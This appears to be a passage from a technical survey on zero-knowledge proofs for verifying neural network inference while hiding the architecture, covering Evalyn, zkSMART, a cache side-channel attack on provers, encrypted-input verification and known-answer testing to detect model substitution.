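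Checking a matrix multiplication takes much less work than doing it. In his doctoral thesis, Cong (2025), in *zkSNARKs for matrix computations*, verifies products by projecting the matrices onto random vectors. Suppose the company claims that

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), AB = (19 22; 43 50),

where semicolons separate rows, and the random vector is r = (2, 1). Multiplying B by r gives (16, 22), and multiplying A by that gives (60, 136). Multiplying the claimed product by r also gives (60, 136). If the company had written 20 instead of 19, the first number would have been 62. For n × n matrices, this takes about n² multiplications instead of n³.

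Evalyn starts with a claim about the network's output and reduces it, operation by operation, to claims about the input and the weights. This chain of steps has the same structure as the network, so sending it would reveal the architecture. The company instead sends a short second proof that a valid chain exists, which Cong and colleagues call a proof of proof.

Cong and colleagues tested Evalyn on chains of identical layers, each with a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix and a sigmoid activation function.

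| | 16 layers | 1,024 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 16.8 million | 1.07 billion |
| Processor threads | 8 | 64 |
| Running time | about 5 minutes | 35 to 37 minutes |
| Peak memory | 4 GB | 87 GB |
| Proof size | 87 KB | 99 KB |

For the larger network, the client needs 0.17 seconds to check the proof. The company needs 2,091 seconds to produce it, almost 600 times the 3.5 seconds it takes to run the network without a proof. The company also has to commit once to the weights, which takes 21 minutes, and once to the structure, which takes 12 minutes.

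The proof barely grows with the network. Its size is proportional to log(Mn), where M is the number of operations and n is the width of the matrices. From 16 to 1,024 layers, it grows by about 2 kilobytes each time the number of layers doubles. A client might therefore be able to estimate the product Mn, but not the shape of the network. By this formula, 1,024 operations on matrices of width 1,024 would produce a proof of the same size as 2,048 operations on matrices of width 512, which have half as many weights in total. The company could prevent this estimate by padding its proofs. If it splits a large model into pieces with separate commitments to save memory, the proof grows, and the client could probably tell how many pieces there are.

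In *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks*, Cong, Chow and colleagues (2026) return to constraint systems, but with whole matrices in place of single numbers. The billion multiplications in the 1,024-layer network would need about a billion constraints in ordinary R1CS. In theirs, the size of the wiring diagram depends on the number of matrices, which is in the thousands. Their system, zkSMART, has the same growth rates as Evalyn and also handles up to a billion weights, but its prover is faster for deep networks. Cong's thesis had presented Evalyn as the way to avoid zkSMART's computationally heavy commitments to intermediate results, so which system is better seems to depend on the version and the network.

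A chain of identical layers is much simpler than a language model. The thesis also applies the methods to attention layers, but the billion-weight test contains none. If Evalyn's prover time and memory kept growing in proportion to the number of weights, proving one pass of Llama-3-8B on a single token would take more than four hours and about 650 gigabytes of memory.

### What the prover's computer reveals

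Zero knowledge covers only what the company sends. In *ZKCache*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) recovered architectures by watching the computer that generates the proof. Their attack runs an ordinary program on the same machine, for example as another customer of the same cloud provider. The program fills part of the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, with its own data, waits briefly, and then measures how long the data take to reload. A slow reload means the prover probably used that part of the cache during the wait.

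Larger filters and more channels make the prover fill in more of its table, which is visible in its pattern of cache use. In tests on VGG16 and ResNet-18 with the proof systems EZKL and *TeleSparse*, the attack identified 98.6% of layer types and 93.2% of hyperparameters. For ResNet-18, it recovered the exact layer order and all connections in 83.3% of trials.

Over 90% of the layers in these familiar networks had configurations that the attackers had already recorded from other models. The attack would do worse on an unusual layer, which may be the part a company most wants to hide. Deng and colleagues also didn't test the attack on the architecture-hiding schemes.

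One proposed defense is to pad groups of similar convolutional layers to a common size. With padding, the attack recovered 24.6% of the hyperparameters of VGG16 on *TeleSparse*, down from 92.7%, and the prover took 53% longer. Padding doesn't hide the layers' types. A company could also generate proofs on a machine it doesn't share.

### Adding an encrypted input

None of these architecture-hiding schemes provides private inference. Guo and colleagues assume a public input, and the prover in Evalyn or zkSMART must know every value in the computation. *NanoZK* states that the provider processes the customer's text unencrypted, as an ordinary AI service does. The law firm would know that the right model had summarised its merger agreement, but the company running the model would have had access to the agreement's full text.

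To protect both sides, a non-interactive system would have to work roughly as follows:

1. The company commits to the encrypted version of its program, including every rotation and bootstrap, as well as to the weights.
2. The firm encrypts its text, using standard parameters and keys that don't depend on the architecture.
3. The company computes the encrypted answer and adds random noise to hide traces of the computation.
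4. It proves that the answer came from the committed program and the firm's ciphertext, and that the added noise is within the allowed range.
5. The firm checks the proof before it decrypts or acts on the answer.

The proof in step 4 must hide the program as well as the weights. No published system appears to do all of this for a neural network.

Riasi and colleagues solve part of this problem with their system, vPIN, which encrypts the image and proves that the server used the convolutional network it had committed to. The setup requires an upper limit on the model's size. They leave the server's privacy to future work, partly because clients could still copy a model from its answers.

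Encryption makes proofs much larger because each multiplication takes many more constraints. Multiplying a weight by an unencrypted pixel takes one constraint. In vPIN, the encrypted pixel consists of points on an elliptic curve, and multiplying a point by a weight means doubling and adding points once for each bit of the weight. An addition takes six constraints and a doubling takes seven, so a direct translation needs at least 104 constraints for an 8-bit weight. Riasi and colleagues use several shortcuts to reduce this number.

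Proving a computation in CKKS is harder still. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026) explains that a ciphertext is built from polynomials of 100 to 600 kilobytes each, and that controlling the noise requires steps such as rounding, which are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. The researchers estimate that, with their improvements, proving a small neural network takes minutes on one processor thread. The networks they tested have between 48 and 192 ciphertext multiplications, with at most two in a row, whereas one block of BERT-base in NEXUS uses 68 levels.

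The 30% overhead that Guo and colleagues report doesn't carry over to encrypted computation. The figure comes from comparing two proofs of the same unencrypted network. The proofs use shortcuts that rely on the structure of convolutions and matrix multiplications on ordinary numbers, and these don't cover the rotations, rescaling and bootstrapping that an encrypted network also contains. Even if the overhead stayed at 30%, it would apply to a much larger total. If proving an encrypted computation took 100 hours, hiding its architecture would add 30 hours.

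Generating the proof under encryption can be faster, because the proof then concerns the original numbers instead of the ciphertexts. But Cascudo and colleagues note that this doesn't work with CKKS, whose arithmetic is approximate. A dishonest server might also learn something from whether the client accepts a proof.

Practical systems exist for narrower tasks. In *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data*, Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang (2026) consider most existing combinations of proofs and homomorphic encryption impractical, and offer a fast one for multiplying a matrix by an encrypted vector. Its proofs are 183 to 250 kilobytes, according to a poster on the scheme. The scheme covers at most one linear layer, and a client that checked each layer separately would learn how many layers there are.

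Other systems do not keep the model secret. In one version of *Maverick* (2026), the client masks the weight matrix before uploading it, so the client must already have the weights. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) also lets a client keep its text private and check the answer, but only for models whose weights anyone can download.

### Testing the model with questions

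Without a proof, the firm could still test the model by mixing questions with known answers into its real requests. Private inference helps because the company running the model can't read the requests, so it can't use its best model only for the tests.

The firm could use Li's 1,400 questions about obscure facts to check which model was run. If the promised model is known to answer 80% of them correctly, a comparable model a tenth as large should answer about 64%, according to Li's trend. The test's random error is only about one percentage point, so the firm would easily notice the difference. At 33 seconds per token and ten tokens per answer, the test would take more than five days.

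But if the company used the small model for only one request in ten, the score would fall by 1.6 points, which the firm could easily mistake for chance. If every answer came with a proof, the firm would detect each substitution.
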